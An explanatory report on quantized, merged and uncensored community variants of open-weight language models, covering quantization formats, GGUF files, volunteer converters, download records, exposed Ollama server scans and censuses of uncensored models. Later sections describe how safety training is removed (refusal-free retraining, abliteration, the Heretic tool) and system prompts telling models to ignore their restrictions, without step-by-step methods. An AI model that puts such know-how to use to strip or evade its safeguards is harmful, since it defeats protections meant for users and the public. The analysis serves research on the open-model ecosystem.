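# Community-made quantized, merged and uncensored versions of open-weight language models

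## How a developer's model becomes the file on a laptop

Community-made variants of open-weight language models are versions that someone other than the developer has compressed, blended with other models or altered, and then published for download. A language model consists mainly of parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model continues a text. Anyone can download the weights of open-weight models, including well-known families such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. Many people who run such a model on their own computer use a variant, usually because the developer's files are too big for the machine, sometimes because they want a model that behaves differently. The three kinds of variant are plain compressed copies, merges and uncensored models.

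Developers of the major families usually end training with a stage intended to limit harmful behaviour. A model with this safety training refuses some requests, such as those for working malware. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) points out that these refusals come from the weights themselves, not from external filters. A company that runs a model as an online service can add filters, but a person who downloads the weights gets only the safeguards trained into them, and can change those.

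Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because many people have converted and measured it. It has about 8 billion parameters, and "Instruct" means that Meta trained it to follow instructions in conversation. Developers publish such models on model hubs, which are websites that host model files. The dominant hub is Hugging Face, where each published page of files is called a repository. Alibaba's Qwen team keeps a similar model, Qwen3-8B, in a 16.4 GB repository that contains the weights in five parts, several small configuration files, a licence, and a README. The README serves as the model card, the description page that visitors see. Model cards are customary but optional, according to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, so a repository may have a long one or none.

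### Quantization

Llama 3.1 8B has 8.03 billion parameters, and Meta's release stores each in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the weights take up about 16.1 GB. A laptop with 16 GB of memory cannot hold both the weights and an operating system. The usual remedy is quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. At 4.89 bits per parameter, the weights take up 4.9 GB and fit easily. Both bit counts come from the documentation of *quantize*, the compression tool included with llama.cpp, a free program for running language models on ordinary processors and graphics cards.

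The smaller file also generates text faster. To produce each new token (a word or a piece of one), the computer has to read through the weights again, and reading 5 GB takes less time than reading 16 GB. On the machine llama.cpp's developers used, the 16-bit model generated 29 tokens a second and the 4.89-bit version 72. The 4.89-bit version was slightly slower at processing the user's prompt, at 822 tokens a second against 923.

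The compression works by rounding. In the older llama.cpp formats, the program cuts the weights into blocks of 32 and keeps one scale, *s*, for each block. It divides every weight *w* by the scale, rounds the result to a whole number *q*, and stores only *q* for each weight. When the model runs, the program uses *s* × *q* in place of *w*. With 4 bits, *q* is one of sixteen codes, from −8 to 7. Suppose the weight furthest from zero in a block is −0.40. A scale of 0.05 puts it exactly on code −8, and some of its neighbours are then rounded as follows.

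| Original weight | Divided by 0.05 | Stored code | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 6.2 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 3 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| −0.07 | −1.4 | −1 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

The error is at most half a step, here 0.025, except for values beyond the top code. An error that size hardly matters for the large weights, but the smallest one has been rounded to zero. With 8 bits the steps are about sixteen times finer, and 0.13 is recovered as 0.129. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the variance of the error as about Δ²/12 for a step of size Δ. Each extra bit halves the step, which cuts the variance to roughly a quarter.

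The example also shows why the blocks are small. If the block had contained a weight of −1.60, the scale would have been 0.20, and −0.07 would have become zero along with 0.02. One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for every weight that shares its scale, so it does far less damage when 32 weights share a scale than when millions do.

### What the names mean

Each compression level has a short name that usually appears in the file name. The digit after Q is the nominal number of bits per weight. In the older formats, a final 0 means that each block stores only a scale, and a final 1 means that it also stores an offset, which helps when the weights in a block are not centred on zero. Q8_0 is 8-bit rounding with a scale and no offset. Each block holds thirty-two 8-bit codes and one 16-bit scale, for a total of 272 bits, or 8.5 bits per weight. llama.cpp's developers measured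 the same figure.

K marks a newer family of formats. It groups weights into super-blocks of 256, divides those into smaller groups, and compresses the groups' scales and offsets as well. S, M and L stand for small, medium and large mixtures, in which some parts of the network get more bits than the nominal figure, so Q4_K_M, nominally a 4-bit format, averages 4.89 bits per weight. Kurt estimates the average at about 4.5, but Kurt's own Q4_K_M file is 69.41 percent smaller than the 16-bit one, which also works out to 4.89. Names beginning with IQ belong to another family, for very strong compression.

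The names are not fully standardized. The L in Q3_K_L refers to llama.cpp's large mixture. In Q4_K_L files made by bartowski, a volunteer who converts many popular models, the L means that the input embeddings and output weights are in Q8_0.

To measure how rounding affects performance, Kurt compressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 13 levels and ran the same five tests on each version, covering school mathematics, common sense, instruction following, general knowledge and truthfulness. The table shows some of the scores alongside llama.cpp's bit counts and its sizes, converted to GB.

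| Level | Bits per weight | Size (GB) | School mathematics (%) | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16.00 | 16.1 | 77.6 | 69.5 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 8.5 | 77.5 | 69.4 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.70 | 5.7 | 78.5 | 69.4 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.9 | 77.4 | 69.2 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.00 | 4.0 | 73.2 | 68.1 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.64 | 3.7 | 68.3 | 65.5 |

Down to Q4_K_M, the differences in test scores are about as large as chance would produce. Two of the older 5-bit formats, Q5_0 and Q5_1, even scored slightly above the original on average, though Kurt cautions that this gain may be noise. Below Q4_K_M, mathematics scores fall first. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.32 for the 16-bit version to 7.56 for Q4_K_M, so the rounding had changed the model's predictions even where the test scores barely moved. None of the five tests contains requests that a model should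 refuse.

### Calibration text

Plain rounding treats every weight alike, but some weights affect the output more than others. An importance matrix, labelled "imatrix" in file names and model cards, records which ones. To make it, the person converting the model runs sample text through it while a program logs how strongly each layer's inputs are activated. The compression tool then sets its scales so that rounding errors fall mostly on weights the sample hardly used. The sample text only guides the rounding and does not train the model. llama.cpp's developers call the option "highly recommended". The benefit is greatest at low bit counts and almost disappears at six bits. In *Semancer 27B i1 GGUF*, mradermacher describes the Q6_K file made with an importance matrix as "practically like static Q6_K", where "static" means made without one.

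Whoever converts the model chooses the text, and practice differs. *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF*, published by bartowski in August 2026, contains copies of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B made with a sample of 583 chunks of 512 tokens. About 63 percent of the chunks were conversations involving tools and reasoning, and the rest were prose. The full text is available in the repository. In 2024 mradermacher, another volunteer, told a user in the discussion *Missing info* that the usual sample was about 164,000 tokens of English from a data set that was not public. Users of files made with undisclosed text cannot check what the rounding favoured, or whether it worked less well for other languages.

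### What a GGUF file holds

Most models for home computers circulate as GGUF files, the format that llama.cpp and Ollama use. GGUF is designed to put everything a program needs to run a model into one file, even when the developer's repository spreads the model over a dozen. The specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, provides for the weights, the chat template, metadata and the tokenizer, which is the vocabulary that turns text into numbered tokens and back. The metadata include the model's architecture, the length of text it can handle and, if the maker fills them in, its licence, the model it came from and the name of the person who quantized it. The architecture is compulsory, and so is the version of the quantization format if the file is compressed, because a program needs them to load the weights.

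A recommended file name lists the model's base name, size, type of training, version and compression level, in that order, so that people can see the key details at a glance. Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Q4_K_M.gguf has all of these except a separate version number. ggml's developers warn that without one, software can mistake the compression level for the type of training.

A language model only continues text, so a conversation has to reach it as one long string with markers that show who is speaking. The chat template is a small script that produces this string. In Google's Gemma 4, the example used in NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf*, one marker and the speaker's role open each turn, and another marker closes it. Other model families use different markers. The template can also add text, as in the format bartowski shows for Qwen3.8-27B, where an instruction to think carefully and check assumptions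 comes before the user's text. Editing the template changes the model's input without changing its weights.

### Who makes the conversions

Making a GGUF file takes little skill. One command converts the developer's weights to a 16-bit GGUF file, and a second, run once for each compression level, compresses it. Hugging Face also hosts a web tool, GGUF-my-repo, that does this without any installation. llama.cpp's developers advise starting from the 16-bit or 32-bit weights, since compressing an already compressed file can severely reduce quality. Their compression tool also lets the user delete whole layers of the network or overwrite the metadata. A repository of "quantized" files therefore normally contains the developer's model with rounded weights, but the process doesn't guarantee this.

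Some developers quantize their own models. Qwen publishes GGUF copies of Qwen3-8B at five quantization levels, from Q4_K_M to Q8_0, and recommends a setting to stop the compressed versions from repeating themselves. In its *Hub documentation*, Hugging Face encourages developers to do this and asks them to put the compressed files in a separate repository with a link to the original. Other people still make their own versions when official ones exist. The hub's page for ggml-org's *Qwen3-4B-GGUF*, a conversion by the makers of llama.cpp, showed a count of 185 quantized versions of Qwen3-4B.

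Companies that make tools for local models are another source. Unsloth, known for its training software, republishes compressed copies of other developers' models, such as *Qwen3.8 27B FP8*, which uses an 8-bit format meant for software other than llama.cpp. LM Studio is a desktop application for finding and running models, and a community account under its name publishes files for its users. The hub marks that account's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-GGUF* as a duplicate of bartowski's repository, and bartowski is the copy's only contributor. Someone who picks its 4.92 GB Q4_K_M file in LM Studio is therefore running a volunteer's conversion of Meta's model.

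Volunteers publish the widest range of files. bartowski offers Qwen3.8-27B in 26 compressed versions, from 29 GB down to 9.4 GB, and recommends Q4_K_M to undecided visitors. For the best speed, bartowski recommends a file one or two gigabytes smaller than the graphics card's memory. The mradermacher account covers less mainstream models. In a 2024 profile, Radermacher described the aim as filling gaps, especially for old or obscure models and those too large for most people to convert.

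Ollama, a program that downloads and runs local models, has its own registry, which is smaller than Hugging Face. Ollama supplies models there already converted, so users type a model's name and may never learn which compression level they got. The program can also download GGUF files directly from Hugging Face, in which case users get whatever file the repository's owner made.

### Conversion on request

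Volunteers like mradermacher compress models on request. A user opens a discussion on the account's request page and links to a model. If the volunteer accepts, the model joins a queue, and a scheduler assigns it to a free machine, which downloads the original, makes the compressed files and uploads them. The files often appear in two repositories, one for static files and one for calibrated files. The card for mradermacher's calibrated set *ChatBerry i1 GGUF*, for example, links to the static one. Request threads can be very brief. In *Request model*, legolasyiu asked for GGUF versions of several experimental models, at least one of them a merge, and most of the replies were just "queued".

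An outage in February 2025 showed how the worker machines that convert models depended on a scheduler for jobs. YOYO-AI had asked in *To request a quant* for a quantized copy of a new coding model. When a helper tried to add it, the command hung, and the public status page had not changed for almost an hour. The scheduler had failed, and about two hours after the failure the workers ran out of jobs, although many conversions were still waiting. Someone restored the service, and the request went into the queue.

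However, when sin2piusc asked in *Info* whether users had requested all of the account's models, 5,401 at the time, mradermacher answered that most were not requests. The visitor also asked where the money came from, and mradermacher replied that there was none: "Somebody has to make ggufs. Nobody did them for me". mradermacher thanks their employer, the German company nethype, for the use of its servers, and a colleague for access to a private supercomputer. Other volunteers have fewer resources. The owner of the request page *Model Requests* accepts nothing above 12 billion parameters because of limited hardware and time, and prefers models for creative writing and role-play.

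These request pages mostly set technical requirements for a model, covering its size, its architecture and whether the software supports it. Some pages offer more than compression. On Robinson Labs' *Request a quant or abliteration*, a visitor can use the same form of discussion to request either compressed files of a model or a build with its refusals removed.

### Merges and uncensored models

A merge is a model made by combining the parameters of two or more existing models, in the simplest case by averaging them, without further training. Skipping training means a merge can cost very little, and hobbyists use the technique to combine, for example, one model's prose style with another's reasoning. A frankenmerge stacks layers from different models, or repeats some layers of one, so the result is larger than the originals. A merge's behaviour on harmful requests depends on what went into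 it.

An uncensored model is a variant that its maker has deliberately altered so that it seldom refuses requests. 10a Labs calls these makers producers, and calls those who convert and republish the results redistributors. Producers use two broad kinds of method. One retrains the model on examples that contain no refusals, until it answers requests it used to decline. The other, known as abliteration, edits the weights directly to suppress refusal, without retraining. Both methods deliberately target the developer's safety training, whereas any change to it in a copy that has only been compressed is a side effect of rounding.

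These groups overlap. Some makers merge uncensored models with others to gain ability, and redistributors compress uncensored models into GGUF files just as they compress Meta's original. A compressed copy of an uncensored model keeps the alteration, so "plain compressed copy" here means only one made from the developer's own weights. Hugging Face's labels do not make this distinction. A repository can name the model it came from and, according to the *Hub documentation*, give its relation to that model as "adapter" (a small add-on to an existing model), "merge", "quantized" or "finetune". No label exists for a model with its refusals removed, and a GGUF file of such a model is correctly labelled "quantized".

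## What people download and run: download records and server scans

The common claim that most people who run local models use community-made variants could mean that most run compressed files, files made by someone other than the developer, or merged or uncensored models. These claims need separate tests because one can be true without the others. For example, Qwen's own Q4_K_M file of Qwen3-8B is compressed but comes from the developer. A volunteer, bartowski, converted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but that version is neither merged nor uncensored.

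Running a downloaded model on a private computer creates no public record, so researchers rely instead on Hugging Face's download records and on scans for Ollama servers that their owners have left open to the internet.

### Hugging Face's download records

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses the longest record, the hub's weekly download history from June 2020 to August 2025. The public can see only each model's last 30 days of downloads, but four members of the team work at Hugging Face, and the team could use its internal logs. The data cover 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models of every type, including image generators, speech recognizers and the small text models behind search tools.

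Raw download counts are misleading because much of the traffic comes from software that fetches models automatically. The researchers counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6 percent of all downloads. For some analyses, the researchers also counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation. Without this limit, old models look far more popular than they are. For example, vLLM, a program for serving models, downloads Meta's small OPT-125M in its automatic tests, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else.

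The daily limit reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it. A server that fetches a model every hour counts once a day instead of 24 times, but it still adds 365 downloads a year, while someone who downloads one file to a laptop and uses it every evening adds only one.

Among models less than a year old, lmstudio-community had the most downloads of any account between August 2024 and August 2025.

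| Account | Share of downloads (%) | What it mainly publishes |
|---|---|---|
| lmstudio-community | 16.4 | Language models converted for LM Studio |
| deepseek-ai | 9.6 | DeepSeek's own models |
| comfy | 5.4 | Repackaged image and video models |
| Qwen | 4.6 | Alibaba's own models |
| mlx-community | 2.6 | Models converted for Apple computers |

lmstudio-community alone had more downloads than DeepSeek and Qwen together. Longpre and colleagues treat it, comfy and mlx-community as a new layer of intermediaries between developers and users, and put their combined share at over 22 percent (the shares in the table add up to 24.4). Not all of this concerns language models. The most popular comfy repositories contain parts of the image generator Flux and a repackaged copy of the video model Wan 2.1. Without comfy, the other two accounts had 19 percent.

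That is still a large share for two accounts that train no major models of their own. LM Studio's downloads are unusually good evidence of local use, since people install the application to run models on their own machines. But a person who tries ten models adds ten downloads and may keep only one of the files.

In the same data, models from unaffiliated individuals made up 33.8 percent of these recent downloads, and models from international or online groups made up another 23.8 percent, together more than half. This total cannot be used to estimate how many people run community-made language models, because many of these individuals and groups publish artistic styles for image generators, an activity that grew rapidly after the release of Stable Diffusion in 2022.

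### Quantized and merged models in the records

Hugging Face's labels often omit how a model was made, so the researchers paid trained annotators to record it by hand. Because they could not do this for all 851,000 models, they took the 200 most downloaded models of each week. This gave a sample of 2,875 different models, which accounted for 49.6 percent of all downloads. The table gives the share of the sample's downloads that went to quantized and merged models.

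| | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized (%) | 0.0 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 12.2 |
| Merged (%) | 0.0 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Quantized models tripled their share of downloads in a year, while merges fell back after 2023. The 12.2 percent share for all quantized models is lower than the 16.4 percent for a single account that publishes mostly quantized ones because the account's share is based only on downloads of new models. The 12.2 percent comes from the annotated sample, which also includes old models that software keeps fetching.

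The overall share is also low because many downloads are of small models or models that don't generate text. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, which take up about 0.8 GB at 16 bits, so it fits on a laptop without compression. Text generators accounted for only 20.3 percent of the sample's downloads that year. If every quantized download had been a text generator, quantized models would have made up about 60 percent of text-generator downloads. The true figure must be lower, because people also quantize image and video models. The same calculation for merges gives at most about 6 percent.

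These ceilings apply to the most popular half of downloads. Hobbyist merges rarely reach a weekly top 200, and neither do most of the thousands of conversions on an account like mradermacher's, so both may be more common among the remaining downloads. The researchers could also include only repositories that were still public when they collected the data, so any that the maker or the hub had already deleted are missing.

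### The figures for 2026

Hugging Face (2026) based the account of intermediaries in its March 2026 spring report largely on the same data, so the report is not independent confirmation. It also attributes 49.6 percent of all downloads to the top 200 models. In the original study, that share of downloads went to the 2,875 models that reached a weekly top 200 at some point in five years, so downloads appear less concentrated than the spring report suggests.

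The 2026 reports also count derivatives, which are models people make by compressing, merging or further training existing ones. In the spring, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in the Qwen family. The summer report, as Constellation Research quotes it, put the number at 151,448, with 180 to 210 new repositories a day over the first seven months of the year. The number had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

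Such counts measure how much people publish, and most of what they publish gets few downloads. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, 华尔街见闻, gives the summer report's figures. Between January and July the number of public models on the hub rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million, but 85.6 percent of them had fewer than 200 downloads in total. 1.5 percent of repositories had 99.2 percent of the downloads. A typical derivative therefore probably has very few users besides its maker.

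Unsloth is an exception. Hugging Face's summer report ranked it the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google, and described it as a community account that publishes quantized builds and builds ready for further training. Other people evidently make their own variants from Unsloth's copies instead of the developer's. Large companies also repackage models. NVIDIA and AMD each published more than 200 new model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other American company, and many of these contain models optimized for their own chips. AMD uploaded many conversions of very large models but no original of that size.

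Developers also publish compressed versions of their own models. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists notable releases from mid-June to mid-July, with their downloads over 30 days. Ornith-1.0-35B, a coding model from DeepReinforce, had 1.14 million downloads in its main repository and another 1.79 million in its official GGUF repository. The official GGUF files for Empero's Qwythos had 2.04 million. Tencent published GGUF versions of its 299-billion-parameter model within eleven days of the model's release. Prism ML compressed the main release itself, publishing Bonsai-27B at just over one bit per weight, which brings it to 3.9 GB.

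*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers a narrower set of about 1,500 language models from well-known developers. It leaves out image generators and embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search. By March 2026, Qwen's models had 942 million downloads and Meta's Llama models had 476 million. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three quarters of all downloads, and those with 7 to 9 billion made up a third of the total. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct led that range with 152 million downloads by late May.

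Lambert and Brand cannot confirm that many people run compressed copies, though one would expect it because the original is too big for many laptops. They left GGUF and MLX copies out of their counts of derivatives (MLX is Apple's software for running models on its own computers). Such copies are especially numerous for small, popular models and would have swamped the fine-tunes they wanted to measure. Their finding that Qwen was the parent of 69 percent of new derivatives in February 2026 therefore covers models that people trained further or adapted, not compressed files. Their lists of the most downloaded large models do include some compressed releases. The 8-bit version of GLM-5, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had 7.9 million downloads, while the 16-bit version did not make the top ten for its size.

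### Downloads and use

The number of downloads can be much higher or lower than the number of users. Lambert and Brand use Hugging Face's definition, which counts any request to the service hosting the model files, so automatic tests, bots and repeated downloads all raise the total. This affects small models most because they take little compute to load in tests. AI coding agents now add to this traffic by contacting the hub directly, according to baeke.info's (2026) summary of new Hugging Face data. In the same data, the share of agent traffic from Anthropic's Claude Code went from 67.8 percent in April to 6.4 percent in May and 44.4 percent in July. Such abrupt changes are unlikely to reflect what people run at home.

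Hugging Face's download counts can also understate use, because a company can download a model once, store it on its own servers and use it for thousands of customers. Some people get models from other sources, such as Ollama's own registry or ModelScope, a Chinese hub that Lambert and Brand mention. Download counts from Ollama's registry would fill part of the gap, but they would have the same weaknesses.

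Lambert and Brand nevertheless find that their other usage data show the same trends as downloads. They compare which developers and countries lead, so the finding gives some confidence that Qwen overtook Llama, but little evidence about whether the people who downloaded Qwen run the original or a compressed copy.

### Ollama servers open to the internet

Server scans reflect actual use more closely than download records do, because they show what someone has installed. Ollama normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but an owner can open it to other machines by changing one setting. It then requires no login, so anyone who finds the server can request its list of models. Some owners may not realize they have done this. KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) points out that Ollama's own example for Docker, a tool for packaging software,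 makes the server reachable from outside by default.

The largest scan is *Silent Brothers*, by SentinelLABS, a security research group, and Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries. Of these hosts, 36 percent were observed only once, while the 13 percent observed more than 100 times generated nearly 76 percent of the data.

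Compressed models were the most common. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format, was present on 48 percent of hosts. Of all the compression levels that SentinelLABS recorded, 72 percent were 4-bit formats and 19 percent were 16-bit. A 16-bit entry doesn't necessarily mean that the host has room for a large uncompressed model, because some models are small. For example, smollm2:135m, found in a smaller scan of European servers, has 135 million parameters and would take up only about 0.3 GB at 16 bits. The most common sizes in the large scan were between 8 and 14 billion parameters.

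SentinelLABS attributes the preference for 4-bit files to the limits of ordinary hardware. That is surely part of the reason, but Q4_K_M also ranked first on the networks of large cloud companies and universities, where memory is often less scarce. Many owners probably just keep the version Ollama supplies by default, which would partly explain the 48 percent.

People with powerful hardware use quantized models too. AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* mentions servers with quantized models that need NVIDIA's H100 or H200 chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars. When Hugging Face analysed the code from an attack on its own systems, closed models returned refusals, and its team used a quantized copy of GLM-5.2. The full model has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits each.

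The leading model families in SentinelLABS's data were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, in that order, whether the researchers counted observations, hosts or days. By the summer of 2026, Hugging Face ranked Qwen first in local use and Gemma second, in a post that traeai reproduces. The rankings may differ because of timing as well as method, since Qwen gained a lot of ground on Llama in 2025 and 2026.

SentinelLABS reports only model families, sizes and formats, which don't show whether a file came from the model's developer or someone else. An abliterated Llama and a merge of two Llama models both have the same architecture as Meta's original, so the family name doesn't distinguish them. A Q4_K_M file of Qwen3-8B could come from Alibaba, Ollama or a volunteer, and it would appear the same in the totals. Model names sometimes include the address of the source, so a scan could in principle count publishers.

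The only figure on safeguards is a count of hosts with standard "uncensored" system prompts, which are instructions placed before every conversation that tell the model to ignore its restrictions. At least 201 hosts had one, or about one in 870. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound because the researchers could see only the prompts that servers exposed. The count also doesn't show how many hosts run uncensored models, since someone can use such a prompt with Meta's unaltered Llama, which may still refuse, and an abliterated model seldom refuses even without one.

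It is unclear how closely the hosts resemble ordinary users. Under one classification, 56 percent were on fixed telecom networks, which include home internet providers. Under another, 32 percent were on telecom and residential networks and 32 percent were with the largest cloud companies. Hosts on home networks tended to have more models installed but were less often running one when scanned, which is consistent with people collecting models and using them occasionally. Scans miss everyone who keeps Ollama's default setting and everyone who uses LM Studio or llama.cpp instead of Ollama.

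### Models that the owner did not install

The owner of an open server may not have chosen the models on it. The security company Rapid7 scanned for open AI servers on 10 November 2026 and read the model lists of 7,675 Ollama servers. According to KIberblick, 4,209 of them (54.8 percent) showed signs that outsiders had accessed them.

Anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can also download models to it, copy them or create new ones. Rapid7 found 3,091 servers with markers such as "zzvitals-beacon" in their model lists, and 1,817 with models that had come from a bare internet address instead of a known registry. Some markers dated from June and were still there in November. The lists on 1,190 servers included names such as gpt-4o, gpt-4 and claude-3-opus. These are closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the entries were presumably small open models that someone had renamed.

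Seventy-nine percent of the servers listed at least one model whose name ends in ":cloud". These models run on Ollama's computers, not on the server that lists them, so listing one doesn't show local use. Rapid7 also sent no requests to the models, so it could not tell which ones anybody used.

It is unclear how much intruders affected SentinelLABS's figures, which come from an earlier period. They are less likely to explain why Q4_K_M ranks first on every type of network than to explain a few hundred unusual prompts. Someone who breaks into a server to use it for free has good reason to install a model that refuses nothing, or to add a prompt telling the model not to refuse. Some of the 201 hosts may therefore reflect the preferences of intruders rather than owners.

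The scans counted servers over different periods and in different ways, so their totals don't show a trend either. SentinelLABS counted every host that appeared over 293 days, and may have counted a home computer several times if its internet address changed. Rapid7 counted 7,675 servers on a single day. A scan in April 2026 found about 25,000 using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, written for insecurestack by the researcher who ran that scan, examined the model lists of 254 sampled addresses in nine EU countries. At each check, only 8 to 12 percent of the servers were handling requests, so an installed model is often idle.

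### The evidence for each claim

Most local users probably run compressed files. On the open Ollama servers, 4-bit formats made up nearly three quarters of the compression levels, and the pattern held in homes, universities and data centres. LM Studio's converted models had more downloads than any developer's repositories. Memory limits also favour compressed files, except for very small models, whose originals already fit on a laptop. The evidence is weaker for private computers than for open servers, but only a large difference between the two groups would overturn the conclusion.

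It is less certain that third parties made most of these files. The figures for lmstudio-community, mlx-community and Unsloth show that they made many, and Ollama's registry probably adds many more, if files that Ollama converted count as third-party files. But some developers' own GGUF files have millions of downloads, and no scan or download study described here divides compressed files by maker. It is plausible that most local users run a file from someone other than the developer. If "community-made" means made by unpaid volunteers, the case for a majority is much weaker, because companies produce or distribute many of the most popular conversions. Volunteers' and companies' files are also hard to separate, since bartowski made some of LM Studio's files.

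The best guess is that a typical local user runs a plain compressed copy of a developer's model. The available figures do not support the claim that most local users run merges or uncensored models. Merges had 1.3 percent of downloads in the annotated sample for 2025, and even if all of them were language models, that would be only about 6 percent of text-generation downloads. Including less popular merges could raise that share, but is very unlikely to make it a majority. There is less evidence about uncensored models, because neither the download study nor the scans identified altered weights. The number of uncensored repositories on Hugging Face would not show how widely they are used, because most repositories have few downloads.

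## Counts of models with their safety training removed

Researchers have counted uncensored models on Hugging Face, where producers mostly publish them, because download records and server scans do not identify altered weights. The totals range from about 6,000 to more than 12,000, depending on how the researchers found the models and what they classed as uncensored. None of the totals measure how much people use the models.

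In September 2026, 10a Labs published the most detailed census, which covers repositories that appeared between January 2024 and early March 2026. The team searched the hub for 43 terms that strongly suggest an uncensored model and 12 that suggest one only in some contexts, along with Chinese and Japanese equivalents. It also collected everything from 15 accounts known for publishing many such models. This produced 17,727 candidates, which the team then sorted using OpenAI's GPT-5.

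| Category | Repositories | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 | 66.1 |
| Producers' own models | 3,471 | 28.1 |
| Merges | 547 | 4.4 |
| Data sets classed as malicious | 178 | 1.4 |
| Total | 12,360 | 100 |

10a Labs calls the 3,471 models "originals", meaning that the account that published each one also removed its safety training. The count excludes developers' own releases.

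GPT-5 rejected the other 5,367 candidates, or 30.3 percent, as false positives, so a keyword search alone would have given a total of 17,727. 10a Labs acknowledges that nobody compared GPT-5's decisions with a human's. It also did not measure how many of the 12,360 models were wrongly included or how many uncensored models the search missed.

10a Labs reports an average of 2.4 copies per model, rounded from 2.35 (8,164 copies divided by 3,471 models). The number of copies varies widely between models. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of the 192 models from one producer, huihui-ai, or more than nine per model. Without huihui-ai, the average falls to 1.9. The ratio also counts repositories rather than conversions, so one volunteer's work on one model can count as two copies. For example, mradermacher often puts static and calibrated files in separate repositories.

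### Producers and redistributors

10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors. Only 24 percent of the producers, about 250 accounts, also redistributed models, while the rest left the conversion to other accounts. 10a Labs saw no sign that producers and redistributors coordinate. The two groups have little need to, because a redistributor can convert the model in any public repository.

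Most producers (61 percent) published a single model, while the 22 most active accounts published 31 percent of all producers' models. Among these accounts, Huihui-ai works mainly on Chinese models, and SicariusSicariiStuff has retrained models on examples without refusals since January 2024.

Redistribution is much more concentrated. mradermacher published 2,905 of the compressed copies, Triangle104 936 and RichardErkhov 364, together 52 percent of them. The three are not fully independent, because RichardErkhov claims to belong to "Team mradermacher". They seem to have different reasons for handling uncensored models. Triangle104 selected models whose names or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". RichardErkhov, a student in Cyprus, has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and the uncensored ones are incidental.

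10a Labs also estimates that 80 percent of mradermacher's output is uncensored, compared with 74 percent of Triangle104's and 6 percent of RichardErkhov's. At least two of these figures look too high. RichardErkhov's 364 uncensored copies are 1.4 percent of its 26,000 models. For mradermacher, 2,905 uncensored copies would be 80 percent of about 3,600 models, but the account is known to have had 5,401. 10a Labs may have divided by the number of repositories its search found, which would be mostly uncensored. The 80 percent estimate is therefore poor evidence that mradermacher mainly serves people who want uncensored models.

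An earlier census found similar concentration. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts up to 9 September 2025. The account mradermacher had 1,593 of them (18.5 percent) and 21.5 percent of the downloads. The top 20 accounts had 54 percent of the repositories and 85.8 percent of the downloads. The top five alone had 60.6 percent of the downloads, a figure that 10a Labs incorrectly cites as the share of models held by the top 5 percent of producers.

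### Growth since 2024

Producers published about 89 newly uncensored models a month from January 2024 to October 2025, and about 338 a month from November 2025 to early March 2026. The increase coincided with the release of Heretic, a free tool by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann that automates abliteration. Abliteration had previously required some knowledge of how a model works internally. 10a Labs found no models made with Heretic from October 2025 and 132 from November, 55.5 percent of that month's new uncensored models. In early 2026 the share was 54 percent. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

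Heretic probably explains most of the increase, but not all of it. Its 54 percent share is about 183 models a month, which leaves about 155 others, still well above the earlier 89. Some of those may also have been made with Heretic, because the method is unidentified or identified only as abliteration for 38 percent of producers' models. But some Heretic users would have altered models without it.

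The 89 figure is also a 22-month average, so it does not show how fast production was growing just before the tool appeared. Sokhansanj found that growth slowed in the months before September 2025 and linked this to a shortage of notable new models to alter. The slowdown makes it less likely that the existing trend alone would have produced the jump.

People who use Heretic also tend to make more models, averaging 4.6 each within a few months, compared with 2.1 for people who retrain models on examples without refusals. Just under half made only one, compared with roughly 70 percent of those who retrain. One account, MuXodious, used Heretic on 72 model families in 79 days.

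Abliteration has overtaken retraining. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 1,620 uncensored models made by training and 548 made by abliteration, in data up to July 2025. By May 2026, abliterated models outnumbered those altered by other methods, according to research that WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) attributes to NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security.

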